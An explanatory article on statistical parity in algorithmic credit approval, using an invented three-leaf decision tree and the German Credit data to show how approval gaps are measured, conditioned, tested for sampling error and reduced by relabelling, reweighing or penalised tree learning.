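# Statistical parity as a fairness criterion: the credit-approval example and its limits

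## Credit approval as a classification problem

Statistical parity is a fairness criterion that a decision system meets when every demographic group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. A bank that approves 70% of male loan applicants, for example, must also approve 70% of female applicants. Some authors call the criterion demographic parity or independence. *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) counted more than twenty notions of fairness from the preceding few years and placed statistical parity among the simplest and most intuitive.

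Lending is a favourite test case in this literature because the decision is a yes or no, it matters a good deal to the applicant, and the lender eventually learns whether the people it approved repaid. Software also increasingly makes the decision alone. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited a US online lending platform where no human took part in approving or pricing loans.

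### From application to decision

A loan application gives the lender a list of facts about the applicant and the loan, such as income, the state of the current account, the loan amount and the number of months. Machine-learning researchers call these facts features and write X for the whole list. The lender wants to know whether the applicant will repay the loan, which the list does not contain. This outcome, Y, equals 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if the applicant defaults. In the *Classification* chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe classification as guessing an unknown Y from a known X. The guess is Ŷ = f(X), where f is a fixed rule. In lending, the guess is also the decision, with Ŷ = 1 meaning approve and Ŷ = 0 meaning deny.

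Most systems compute a score on the way. The natural one is the probability of repayment given the features,

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

or in words, the share of repayers among people whose features are x. The lender then picks a threshold t and approves everyone whose score lies above it. Verma and Rubin follow one applicant from a real German data set through these steps. Alice, as they call her, is a 22-year-old skilled employee who wants 1,567 marks over 12 months to buy a television. Those facts, with others about her savings, housing and past credit, are her X. The model puts her probability of being a good credit risk at 88%, which is her score. That is high enough for the decision "good", and the recorded outcome in her file is also "good". US regulators have much the same procedure in mind in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), where a credit scoring system is one that evaluates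 creditworthiness "mechanically", from attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction.

The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs the lender. Lowering it means approving more people who will default but rejecting fewer who would repay. If both mistakes cost the same, which they seldom do, the lender should approve anyone whose probability of repayment exceeds 1/2, since this rule makes the fewest errors. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive explainer published by Google, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt imagine a bank that earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. An applicant who repays with probability p earns this bank 300p − 700(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.7. The bank should therefore refuse applicants whose probability of repayment is below 0.7, even if they are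 more likely than not to repay.

The protected attribute, G, is the characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that defines the groups being compared. It may or may not be among the features, and the lender may not have it. US law bars lenders from collecting it for loans other than mortgages, so Coots and colleagues used estimates of race and gender that the platform had derived from applicants' names.

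### A tree with three leaves

The rule f can take many forms, and one of the easiest to check by hand is a decision tree, which is in effect a flow chart. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, explains how to read one. The reader starts at the root, answers the question there, follows the branch for that answer, and repeats this until reaching a leaf. Each leaf is labelled with the class assigned to the case, taken from a fixed list of mutually exclusive classes. In the more formal definition in *Local Statistical Parity for the Estimation of Fair Decision Trees* (2025), each question compares a single feature with a fixed number, and each leaf holds one constant prediction. Everyone who reaches the same leaf therefore gets the same decision, however much they differ in other ways.

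In this invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. The lender uses a decision tree with two questions. The first is whether the applicant's current account is healthy or weak. Applicants with a healthy account go to leaf 1, and the lender approves them. For applicants with a weak account, the second question is whether the loan is short or long. Short loans go to leaf 2, where the lender approves them, and long loans go to leaf 3, where the lender denies them.

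| Leaf | Applicants | Decision (Ŷ) | Group A | Group B | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy account | Approve | 360 | 120 | 90% |
| 2 | Weak account, short loan | Approve | 120 | 100 | 70% |
| 3 | Weak account, long loan | Deny | 120 | 180 | 40% |
| All | | | 600 | 400 | 70.6% |

Take a woman from group B who has a weak account and wants a short loan. Her answer at the root is "weak", so she moves on to the second question. Her answer there is "short", which puts her in leaf 2, and she gets the loan. If she had asked for a long loan, she would have ended in leaf 3 and been refused. A man from group A with the same account and request would have followed the same path. An applicant with a healthy account is never asked about the length of the loan. Quinlan points out that it is normal for a path through a tree to involve only some of the features.

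The last column of the table serves as the score, which is 0.9 for everyone in leaf 1, 0.7 in leaf 2 and 0.4 in leaf 3. The tree therefore makes the same decisions as a lender whose threshold is 1/2. With the profits and losses per loan that Wattenberg and colleagues assume, the lender would break even on average on the 220 applicants in leaf 2.

The example also makes the simplifying assumption that the two groups repay at the same rate within each leaf. An applicant with a healthy account has a 90% chance of repaying, whether from A or B. Real risk scores often err differently for different groups. When Coots and colleagues rebuilt the platform's risk model without race or gender, it underestimated default rates for Black borrowers and somewhat overestimated them for women. The invented tree has no such errors, so they can't explain any difference between the groups in its decisions.

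A single tree with two questions is cruder than anything a bank would use today, but models built from decision trees are still in use. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, summarise workshops that European banking supervisors held with 13 banks. They report that, for credit scoring, the banks mainly used such models, but warn against generalising from so few. None of the 13 used generative AI for credit scoring, according to the accompanying slides, the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). Software at these banks mostly supported a human decision, though small retail loans often went through automatically. Other lenders have moved on from trees. Affirm, a US company that lends to shoppers at the checkout, now uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, as PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit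 Score Can’t See* (2026) reports. The choice of model makes no difference to how statistical parity is assessed, because the criterion concerns only the decisions and the groups. A tree is useful as an example because anyone can recount its decisions.

### Base rates and the confusion table

The base rate of a group is the share of its members who would repay. Multiplying the number of people in each leaf of the table by the leaf's repayment rate gives the number who would repay. In group A, this is 324 people in leaf 1, 84 in leaf 2 and 48 in leaf 3, for a total of 456 out of 600, or 76%. In group B, it is 108, 70 and 72, for a total of 250 out of 400, or 62.5%. The base rates differ because the groups have a different mix of members, with a healthy account held by 60% of group A but only 30% of group B. In the example, people with the same kind of account and loan repay at the same rate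 in both groups.

Comparing decisions with outcomes gives a table with four cells, which statisticians call a confusion table. Two cells contain correct decisions and the other two contain mistakes.

| | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (Ŷ = 1) | True positives: 586 (408 A, 178 B) | False positives: 114 (72 A, 42 B) |
| Denied (Ŷ = 0) | False negatives: 120 (48 A, 72 B) | True negatives: 180 (72 A, 108 B) |

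Here, "positive" means the good result, repayment or approval. A true positive is an approved applicant who repays the loan, and a false positive is an approved applicant who defaults. A false negative is a rejected applicant who would have repaid, and a true negative is a rejected applicant who would have defaulted. Barocas and colleagues warn that models of default risk often treat default as the positive class instead, and that this regularly causes confusion.

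Accuracy is the share of decisions in the two correct cells, which here is (586 + 180) / 1,000, or 76.6%. No other assignment of "approve" and "deny" to these three leaves is more accurate. But this is only six percentage points better than approving everyone, which would be right about the 706 repayers and so reach 70.6% without looking at any applications. Barocas and colleagues also show that high accuracy can mean little, using the example of a model that always predicts that a person will have no fatal traffic accident next year, which is nearly always right but useless.

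Rates within each column are more informative. The true positive rate, the share of repayers whom the lender approves, is 586 out of 706, or 83%. The false positive rate, the share of defaulters whom the lender approves, is 114 out of 294, or about 39%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates because the lender approves more repayers and more defaulters.

The tree makes 234 mistakes because every leaf contains both repayers and defaulters, whom the two questions cannot tell apart. Quinlan calls features inadequate when cases with identical values belong to different classes. More features help, but only modestly in lending. One common measure of a score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen repayer as safer than a randomly chosen defaulter, where 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect. Coots and colleagues' rebuilt model, which had every risk variable the platform used, reached about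 67%, while the three-leaf tree reaches 77%. The comparison is a little unfair to the real model, which ranked only people the platform had already screened and approved, but the invented lender's task is certainly not unusually hard.

The example also includes information that no real lender has. The bottom row of the confusion table shows how many of the 300 people refused loans would have repaid them. Coots and colleagues could observe repayment only for 79,251 loans that the platform had paid out, not for applicants it had refused. A lender can therefore count its false positives but has to estimate its false negatives. As Barocas and colleagues explain, the formal set-up also assumes that Y is a fixed fact about the applicant that the decision cannot change. This is doubtful for loans, since a high interest rate may itself push a borrower into default. The example keeps the assumption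 so that the arithmetic stays exact.

### Leaving the group out of the data

A lender who never looks at G can still approve the groups at different rates. Neither question in the invented tree concerns G, and deleting that column from the lender's files would not change any decision. The lender still approves 80% of group A and 55% of group B, because a weak account and a long loan are more common in B. Those features also carry information about the group, as B supplies 40% of all applicants but 60% of leaf 3. Barocas and colleagues show that many features, each only faintly correlated with group membership, can together predict it with high accuracy, so a model trained without G may recover it from the other columns and end up as practically the same rule as one trained with G. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works for the lender Upstart, lists ZIP codes, surnames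 and occupations among the features that can help predict group membership in credit data. Removing G also does not reliably favour the group one might expect. Coots and colleagues calculated that including race and gender in the risk model, which US law forbids, would have raised approvals of women by 1.5 percentage points and lowered approvals of Black applicants by 3.

Whether the gap of 25 percentage points between A and B is fair is a separate question, and the example allows more than one answer. The lender can argue that it treats people with the same account and the same loan identically, and that A really does repay more often than B. That defence is not always available. In the simulation by Wattenberg and colleagues, the two groups are equally likely to repay, but a single threshold still gives one of them fewer loans, only because the scores are distributed differently in the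 two groups. A rule based on approval rates alone would require both lenders to close the gap.

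## What statistical parity requires and how it is measured

The rule fits in one equation, which must hold for every pair of groups a and b:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b).

The invented tree breaks the rule because the chance of approval is 0.80 in group A and 0.55 in group B.

Statistical parity requires the decision Ŷ and the group G to be independent, so that knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. If they were independent, the share of applicants who belong to B and get a loan would equal B's share of applicants multiplied by the overall approval rate. B supplies 40% of the applicants and the tree approves 70% of everyone, so the product is 28%, or 280 people. The actual number is 220. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Fairness Through Awareness* that under parity, someone who sees only a person's outcome learns nothing about that person's group. Under the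 tree, a randomly chosen applicant has a 40% chance of coming from B, but this rises to 60% if the lender refused the loan and falls to 31% if the lender granted it.

Real approval rates are almost never exactly equal, so Dwork and colleagues allow some slack, which they write as ε. They take the two groups' probabilities for each possible outcome, add up the absolute differences and halve the total. A system satisfies parity "up to bias ε" if the result is no larger than ε. For the tree, this gives

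½ × (|0.80 − 0.55| + |0.20 − 0.45|) = 0.25.

With only two outcomes, the formula always gives the gap in approval rates, here 25 percentage points. It also works for more than two outcomes, such as a choice among several card offers.

### Repayment plays no part

The equation does not include the outcome Y, so the tree's gap would still be 25 points whether all 700 approved applicants repaid or all 700 defaulted.

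This lets a lender compute the gap on the day it makes its decisions, without waiting years to see who repays. The calculation includes the 300 people it refused, although nobody will ever learn whether they would have repaid. The criterion also doesn't depend on the quality of past records. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, imagine an employment bureau with records of which candidates companies hired. The companies systematically favoured Caucasian men for senior posts, so a model that reproduced the records perfectly would score 100% for accuracy and reproduce the favouritism too. Comparing selection rates would expose the pattern even though every one of those decisions counts as correct in the records.

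Under statistical parity, a loan to someone who repays counts the same as a loan to someone who defaults. This causes most of the criterion's problems.

### Origins and names

Computer scientists took up the criterion in the late 2000s. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) counts a 2009 paper by Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy among the early work that adopted it. They wrote of "independency constraints", under which a classifier should predict as well as it can while its predictions stay independent of the protected attribute. In 2011 Kamiran and Calders called the approval gap the "discrimination" of a classifier and looked for ways to reduce it with little loss of accuracy. That year Dwork and colleagues gave the definition with ε, under the name statistical parity, but argued that it is inadequate as a notion of fairness. Researchers continued to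 study it, and the 2024 paper calls it "arguably the most widely studied fairness criterion".

Statistical parity is also called demographic parity or independence, and Verma and Rubin list group fairness, equal acceptance rate and benchmarking as other names. "Group fairness" can be confusing because other authors, including Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, use it for all criteria that compare groups. A few people call statistical parity "disparate impact", a legal term with a different meaning.

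### Gap and ratio

Two common measures of statistical parity are the approval gap and the ratio of the lower approval rate to the higher. For the tree, the ratio is 0.55 / 0.80, or about 0.69, so an applicant from B is about 69% as likely to get a loan as an applicant from A. US discussions of disparate impact often compare this ratio with 0.8, a benchmark known as the four-fifths rule.

The two measures are easy to confuse when both are written as percentages. Kamiran and Calders give a toy table of ten job applicants in which four of the five men and two of the five women get the job. They report that a woman is 40% less likely to be accepted "in absolute numbers", which is the gap between 80% and 40%. Relative to the men's rate, the women's is 50% lower.

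The measures can also rank two lenders differently by how far each is from parity. Suppose a stricter lender approves 20% of applicants from A and 10% from B.

| | Invented tree | Stricter lender |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates, A and B | 80% and 55% | 20% and 10% |
| Approval gap | 25 points | 10 points |
| Ratio of approval rates (B to A) | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Denial rates, A and B | 20% and 45% | 80% and 90% |
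| Ratio of denial rates (A to B) | 0.44 | 0.89 |

The stricter lender is much closer to parity when measured by the gap in approval rates, but further away when measured by their ratio, because it approves applicants from A at twice the rate of those from B. Its ratio of denial rates is close to 1, so it looks closer to parity again by that measure. The gap is the same size whether one counts approvals or denials, since a group's denial rate is 100% minus its approval rate.

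I don't think either measure is simply the right one, and the choice depends on the harm in question.

The difference in approval rates is the number of additional people in every 100 from B who would get a loan if the lender approved them at A's rate. It is 25 for the tree and 10 for the stricter lender. The ratio is more informative when approvals are rare, because a difference of 10 points can then be half of one group's approval rate. Kamiran and Calders chose the difference because standard statistical tests are built on it and it is intuitive, though they acknowledge that similar arguments exist for the ratio.

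### Sampling error

For these 1,000 applicants the gap is exactly 25 points and there is nothing uncertain about it. Uncertainty comes in when someone wants to know how the tree would treat future applicants, for whom these 1,000 are only a sample. The usual standard error for a difference between two proportions is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 600 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 400) ≈ 0.030,

or about 3 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 19 to 31 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from B, which has fewer applicants and an approval rate nearer to one half.

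With a tenth as many applicants, 60 from A and 40 from B, the same rates would give an interval of roughly 7 to 43 points. In the toy table of ten job applicants, the interval around the 40-point gap runs from below zero to above 90. The formula is crude for groups of five, but a table that small can't establish much.

In large samples, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. Dividing the tree's gap by its standard error gives 8.4, far above the conventional threshold of about 2. A lender with a million applicants would also pass that threshold with a gap of half a percentage point, which hardly anyone would call serious. Kamiran and Calders point out that a test can show that a difference exists but not how severe it is, so it is better to report the gap with its interval.

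Published comparisons don't always report the uncertainty in the gap between groups. Verma and Rubin trained a classifier on the German credit data, which covers 1,000 people. It predicted good credit for 81% of married or divorced men and 75% of married or divorced women, and they concluded that it violates statistical parity. If the comparison had included all 1,000 people, split evenly by sex, the 95% confidence interval for the 6-point gap would run from about 1 to 11 points. The actual interval is wider because the comparison left out single men.

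### Which people to compare

The tree does not use G but still has a gap. Kamiran and Calders call this kind of disparity the redlining effect, after the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

It is not obvious who belongs in the comparison. Dwork and colleagues describe parity as a match between the people who receive a decision and "the population as a whole". That is clear for a system that classifies everybody, but a lender decides only about applicants. Suppose A and B each make up half of the adults in the lender's town. Matching the town would mean giving 350 of the 700 loans to each group, which would approve 58% of applicants from A and 87.5% of those from B. Statistical parity among applicants would instead give 420 loans to A and 280 to B. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) uses a separate term, equal selection parity, for requiring that groups receive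 equal numbers of favourable decisions whatever their size.

If the comparison covers only applicants, a lender can close the gap by discouraging people from applying. The tree refuses all 180 applicants from B in leaf 3. If the lender's website had discouraged 125 of them from applying, B would have 275 applicants and still 220 approvals, a rate of 80%. The gap would disappear without the lender making any more loans. Dwork and colleagues recount a newspaper report of similar steering, in which a tracking network sorted visitors to a credit card company's website into 66 groups, and the company used the groups to decide which cards to show them. Comparing approval rates for any one card would miss any disparity in who was shown that card.

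### Conditional statistical parity

Many people would object that the tree's gap is no cause for complaint if B's applicants simply have weaker accounts and want longer loans. Conditional statistical parity builds this objection into the definition. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, explain it with courts that decide whom to detain before trial. Among defendants with the same number of prior convictions, the courts should detain black and white defendants at equal rates. If L stands for the factors that count as legitimate, the condition for lending is

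P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = b)

for every value l.

The verdict on the tree depends entirely on what goes into L:

- With nothing in L, the condition is ordinary statistical parity and the gap is 25 points.
- With account status in L, there is no gap among applicants with healthy accounts, all of whom get loans. Among those with weak accounts, the tree approves 120 of 240 from A and 100 of 280 from B, or 50% against 36%, a gap of 14 points.
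- With account status and loan length in L, the gap is zero everywhere. The tree approves everyone in leaves 1 and 2 and nobody in leaf 3, whatever their group.

Any deterministic rule that leaves out G, like this tree, satisfies conditional statistical parity once L contains all of the rule's inputs, because people with identical inputs get identical decisions. For example, a lender that decided by shoe size would pass if shoe size counted as legitimate. The condition then amounts to a ban on using G. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that such a ban, which they call fairness through blindness, does not necessarily reduce racial disparities. They see conditional statistical parity as a way to mitigate this weakness, but it can only do so if L leaves out some of the rule's inputs.

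So the argument has to be about L. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) counts a factor as legitimate if ethics, the law or both can justify it. Those are the right standards, but they settle few cases. One obvious consideration is whether the factor predicts repayment. In the example, people with weak accounts repay 70% of short loans but only 40% of long ones, so a lender has a reason to consider loan length. But long loans have smaller monthly payments, and people with little money may ask for one because they can't afford a shorter loan.

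A factor can look innocent and still be a poor choice for L. Makhlouf and colleagues report that staff at St George's Hospital Medical School used to reject applications with grammar and spelling mistakes, which they took as signs of poor English. Such mistakes were more common among non-native speakers, and a screening system built on the staff's past decisions came to associate race, birthplace and address with rejection. Fluency in English is a reasonable requirement for a medical student, but including spelling in L would have hidden part of the disparity that needed explaining.

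There are also good reasons to condition on other factors when comparing groups. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) gives the example of a job in which gender is uncorrelated with skill among people of the same education and physical ability, but correlated with it if an employer ignores those factors. An overall comparison can then suggest a difference in treatment where none exists. In the extreme case, called Simpson's paradox, a pattern in a whole population reverses within its parts. Something similar happened in the German data when Verma and Rubin controlled for loan amount, credit history, employment and age. The predicted rates became 46% for men and 49% for women, so women were now slightly ahead. Verma and Rubin considered that difference minor and judged that the classifier satisfied the conditional criterion.

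Treating people with the same L equally can still disadvantage one group. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) describes a case in which accepting men and women with the same credit history at the same rate disadvantages women. This could happen, for instance, if women were more reliable borrowers than men with the same history, perhaps because joint loans were recorded under their husbands' names.

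Measurement gets harder as L grows, because the lender has to compare approval rates at every level of the legitimate factors. Account status splits the 1,000 applicants into two large sets, but splitting them by income to the nearest dollar would leave almost everyone with nobody to compare against.

### Lotteries

A lender could satisfy statistical parity by ignoring the applications and approving each person with 70% probability. On average, this lottery would approve 420 people from A and 280 from B. About 494 of them would repay and 206 would default, whereas the tree approves the same number of people, of whom 586 repay and 114 default.

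The lottery isn't obviously unfair, so the fact that it satisfies parity doesn't prove the criterion absurd. The lottery also meets the rival standard that Dwork and colleagues propose, that similar individuals should receive similar treatment, since it treats all individuals alike. It is useless to the lender, but parity was never meant to ensure usefulness. In practice, designers look for the most accurate or profitable rule among those that satisfy parity.

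The lottery also shows why parity is defined in terms of probabilities. It satisfies parity exactly, even though the two groups' approval rates would differ by chance in any single draw. With 600 and 400 applicants, a gap of 5 percentage points would be unremarkable.

### Careless selection

A more damaging case is a lender that chooses carefully in one group and badly in the other. Suppose the lender keeps its 480 approvals in A, of whom 408, or 85%, repay. To approve 80% of B, it needs 320 approvals. If it chooses them at random, about 200, or 62.5%, will repay. A lender hostile to B could get a worse result by starting with the applicants least likely to repay, approving all 180 people in leaf 3, all 100 in leaf 2 and only 40 of the 120 in leaf 1. Then 178 of the 320, or 56%, would repay.

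Both versions satisfy statistical parity exactly, but both reject some of B's safest applicants while approving people far more likely to default. The hostile lender turns away 80 applicants with healthy accounts, and drawing by lot turns away about 24. In both cases, the lender's resulting records exaggerate the difference in risk between A and B.

Dwork and colleagues call the deliberate form a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people can use the bad results to justify future discrimination. They add that something similar apparently happens in hiring, where some firms make sure to interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones.

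Choosing the wrong people from a group doesn't require malice. Dwork and colleagues also imagine an organisation that looks for talent among economics students. In one group the most talented people go into finance, while in the other they go into science and engineering. Because the organisation applies the same test to everyone, it picks the wrong people from the second group, even if it picks the right number. A lender with long experience of group A and little of group B could make the same kind of mistake. Detecting it requires repayment data, which statistical parity doesn't use, unlike criteria such as equalized odds.

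### Combinations of attributes

Parity between men and women and between racial groups does not guarantee parity for black women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show this with a population that has equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. A classifier accepts all the black men and all the white women, and nobody else. It therefore accepts half of each sex and half of each racial group, so parity holds for sex and race separately, but the acceptance rate is 100% for black men and zero for black women.

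Parity across every combination of protected attributes does imply parity on each attribute alone, as *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) notes. For example, the approval rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for black women and white women, and the same is true for men, so if all four groups have the same rate, women and men do too.

Few real systems are as extreme as the example, but *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) stresses that the problem can arise unintentionally. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common methods for making classifiers fair often work for each attribute separately but leave substantial violations for combinations of attributes.

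The natural remedy is to check combinations of attributes as well, but their number grows quickly. Kearns and colleagues count 1,024 groups defined by ten protected attributes, which is more than the invented lender has applicants. Parity also cannot hold for every possible set of people, since the 300 applicants whom the tree refused are themselves a set with an approval rate of zero. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a reasonably simple rule can define using the protected attributes. They prove that searching for a badly treated group is essentially the same problem as learning to predict the decisions from those attributes. This is intractable in the worst case, but in practice it can often be done with ordinary learning methods. In an experiment on crime data with 18 protected attributes, they used such methods to train classifiers with roughly equal false positive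 rates across a very large class of groups.

Their definition also accounts for tiny groups, whose approval rates are mostly noise. It multiplies the difference between a group's approval rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and requires the product to stay below a chosen limit. For B in the running example, the product is 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.06. For a group of ten applicants, all of whom the lender refuses, it is 0.01 × 0.70, or 0.007. A limit of 0.01 would rule out the lender's treatment of B but allow it to refuse all ten, even though checks on combinations are supposed to protect small minorities within minorities.

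## Decision trees on the German Credit data

Alice, the borrower in Verma and Rubin's example, comes from the German Credit data, a file of 1,000 bank loans. Lenders seldom share their own records, so a huge number of studies still rely on this file, as Szepannek and Lübke (2021) note in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*. It lists 20 features for each borrower, including the state of the current account, loan length and amount, housing, age, and a combined code for sex and marital status. The class label is the recorded outcome (Y), good or bad.

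The best-known version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), lacked background information and had serious errors in its code table. The statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the errors in 2019, and the repository now also hosts a corrected file, *South German Credit* (2019). Of the 1,000 loans, which date from 1973 to 1975, 700 are labelled "good", meaning that the borrower complied with the contract, and 300 are labelled "bad". The bank's real share of bad loans was far lower. Szepannek and Lübke put it at around 5% in the original sources.

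### All 1,000 borrowers had been approved

The sample contains only loans the bank approved, so it can't show approval rates. If young borrowers have fewer good outcomes than older ones, that is a difference in base rates, and the bank may have approved the two groups at equal or very different rates.

Descriptions of the file often obscure what the label records. Verma and Rubin describe it as a good or bad credit score, and Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013), in *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, describe it as the result of a scoring procedure. An approval gap appears only once a researcher trains a model on the file and treats its predictions as decisions. This is a valid exercise, but it tests the model on people a bank had already selected.

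The bank also partly determines some of the features. In *Fairness Beyond Binary Decisions*, Kanubala, Valera and Gupta point out that the amount and duration of a loan are part of the lender's decision and may themselves be discriminatory. A tree that splits on duration could then carry past inequality in loan terms over into approvals.

Oversampling bad loans distorts the scores. Relative to good loans, the file has about eight times as many bad ones as the bank did. If a model trained on the file gives a borrower an even chance of repaying, the odds of repayment at the bank would be about 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. Under the weights given on the 1994 page, approving a bad borrower is five times worse than refusing a good one, so a lender should approve only people whose chance of repaying exceeds 5/6, or 83%. In the invented example, only leaf 1 would qualify, and the lender would approve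 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

### One code for single men and married women

The 6-point gap that Verma and Rubin found between married or divorced men and women came from a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, rather than a decision tree. The code that the 1994 page gives to married, separated and divorced women also covers single men. According to the corrected documentation, nobody can determine a borrower's sex from it, so Alice, recorded as a married woman of 22, may have been a single man. Verma and Rubin meant to leave single men out of the comparison but counted them as women.

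So the 6-point gap is not evidence about men and women, and much of its size is due to the sampling. The classifier approved 86% of good borrowers in both groups, so the whole gap comes from the bad borrowers, where it approved 70% of the supposed men and 55% of the supposed women. Weighting the bad loans back down to 5% of the total shrinks the gap to about 1 point.

The mistake has also spread to software. AIF360, an open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing unfairness in models, has included code that labels the shared category "female".

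Szepannek and Lübke report that 11 of the 20 features needed some correction. The two labels for foreign workers, for instance, were swapped, so 96.3% of the borrowers appeared to be foreign when the true figure was 3.7%. Swapped labels don't affect a tree's predictions, because the learning algorithm treats the codes as arbitrary names, but they mislead anyone who reads the tree. Age is not among the 11, so it is a safer protected attribute than sex for work on this dataset.

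### How a tree picks up a proxy

A learning algorithm builds a tree from the top. At each node it compares the available questions and keeps the one that best separates good outcomes from bad. A common measure is information gain, which starts from the entropy of the outcomes. If a share p of the cases are good, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit when good and bad outcomes are equally common, and 0 when all cases have the same outcome. The information gain of a question is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy after it, weighted by the number of cases in each branch.

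In the invented example, 70.6% of the applicants would repay, which gives an entropy of 0.874 bits. The account question splits them into a group of 480, of whom 90% would repay, and a group of 520, of whom about 53% would. The average entropy falls to 0.744 bits, a gain of 0.130. Splitting on G, whether an applicant belongs to A or B, would gain only 0.015 bits, so the algorithm would choose the account question even if the lender let it use G. Once the tree has all three leaves, splitting on G would gain nothing, because A and B repay at the same rate within each leaf.

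The same formula also measures how much the account question reveals about the group. Here the gain is 0.064 bits, about half of what the question reveals about repayment. An ordinary algorithm never calculates this figure. It selects a question because the answer helps predict Y, even if the answer also reveals information about G.

Kamiran and colleagues give the German file as an example. Its outcomes correlate with age, and removing the age column does not help much, because home ownership and other features predict age well. (Housing is one of the features with wrong labels, so the proxy is real but may not be home ownership.)

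Kamiran and Calders measured the effect on four datasets by training one tree with the protected attribute and another without it.

| Data | Protected attribute | Gap with it | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Age (probably) | 11.09 points | 9.32 points |
| Census Income, US | Sex | 16.48 points | 16.65 points |
| Communities and Crimes, US | Share of black residents | 40.14 points | 38.07 points |
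| Dutch census of 2001 | Sex | 34.91 points | 17.92 points |

They do not name the attribute next to the German result. It was almost certainly age, since the AIF360 code splits borrowers at age 25 "as proposed by Kamiran and Calders" in *Classifying without discriminating* (2009), their earlier paper with experiments on credit approval.

Dropping the attribute halved the gap in the Dutch data, where much of it evidently depended on sex directly. In the US census data, the gap grew slightly. The German change of 1.77 points is too small to mean much, because *FairUDT* (Zahid, Ali and colleagues, 2025) counts 190 borrowers aged 25 or under, and 1.77% of 190 is three or four people. Most of the gap in the German data remains without the attribute.

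### Changing the training data

If the trouble lies in the records, a lender can alter them before training. Kamiran and Calders call one way of doing this massaging. It changes some recorded outcomes from bad to good in the disadvantaged group and the same number from good to bad in the other, until both groups have the same share of good outcomes. The number of changes needed in each group is

M = (gap in recorded outcomes) × (size of A) × (size of B) / (total).

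The base rates of the invented groups differ by 13.5 points, so M = 0.135 × 600 × 400 / 1,000 = 32.4, which the method rounds up to 33. To decide whose records to change, the method trains an ordinary model and ranks people by score. It then promotes the defaulters in B with the highest scores and demotes the repayers in A with the lowest. With the leaf rates as scores, it promotes all 12 of B's defaulters in leaf 1 and 21 of the 30 in leaf 2, and demotes 33 of A's 48 repayers in leaf 3.

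The two groups now have almost the same share of good outcomes, at 70.5% and 70.75%. The share rises to 92.5% in leaf 1 and 79.5% in leaf 2 and falls to 29% in leaf 3, so a lender with a threshold of 1/2 still approves applicants in leaves 1 and 2 and denies those in leaf 3. The approval gap therefore remains 25 points.

Reweighing leaves the records alone and makes some of them count for more. Each person gets the weight

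W(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y),

which is the share of such people one would expect if group and outcome were independent, divided by the actual share. For repayers in B, this is 0.4 × 0.706 / 0.25, or 1.13. Defaulters in B get 0.78, repayers in A 0.93 and defaulters in A about 1.23. The weighted records satisfy parity exactly. Again nothing happens to the decisions, because the weighted repayment rates in the three leaves are 89%, 70% and 42%, on the same sides of 1/2 as before. For algorithms that cannot handle weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and delete others to similar effect.

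The invented tree is a hard case because it has only two questions. With more features to choose from, an algorithm may select different questions after the records change, which may shrink the gap. In the US census data, Kamiran and colleagues cut the gap from 16.65 points to 3.32 by training a tree on cleaned records, while accuracy fell from 86.01% to 84.44%. They acknowledge that cleaning the records does not guarantee any particular gap in the final model.

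Whether it makes sense to alter the records depends on what the label stands for. Kamiran and Calders had in mind labels such as those in the employment bureau's biased hiring records, where changing a label could correct an injustice. In the German file, the label records whether someone kept to a loan contract, and massaging relabels some people who did as people who didn't. One could still defend this as a way to bring a model closer to parity, but not as a way to correct faulty records.

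### Penalising questions that reveal the group

Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2010), in *Discrimination aware decision tree learning*, changed the learning algorithm instead. Their algorithm scores each question by calculating its information gain about the outcome and subtracting its information gain about the protected attribute. A question that predicts repayment mainly by identifying the group therefore loses most of its score.

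For the account question in the invented example, the difference is 0.130 − 0.064, or 0.066 bits. For the question about loan length, which the algorithm considers only for people with weak accounts, it is 0.065 − 0.015, or 0.050 bits. Both differences are positive, so the penalty would change nothing unless the lender had better questions available.

The results on real data were disappointing too. In their 2013 overview, Kamiran and colleagues report that the new criterion alone did little to reduce discrimination, and call this a surprising failure.

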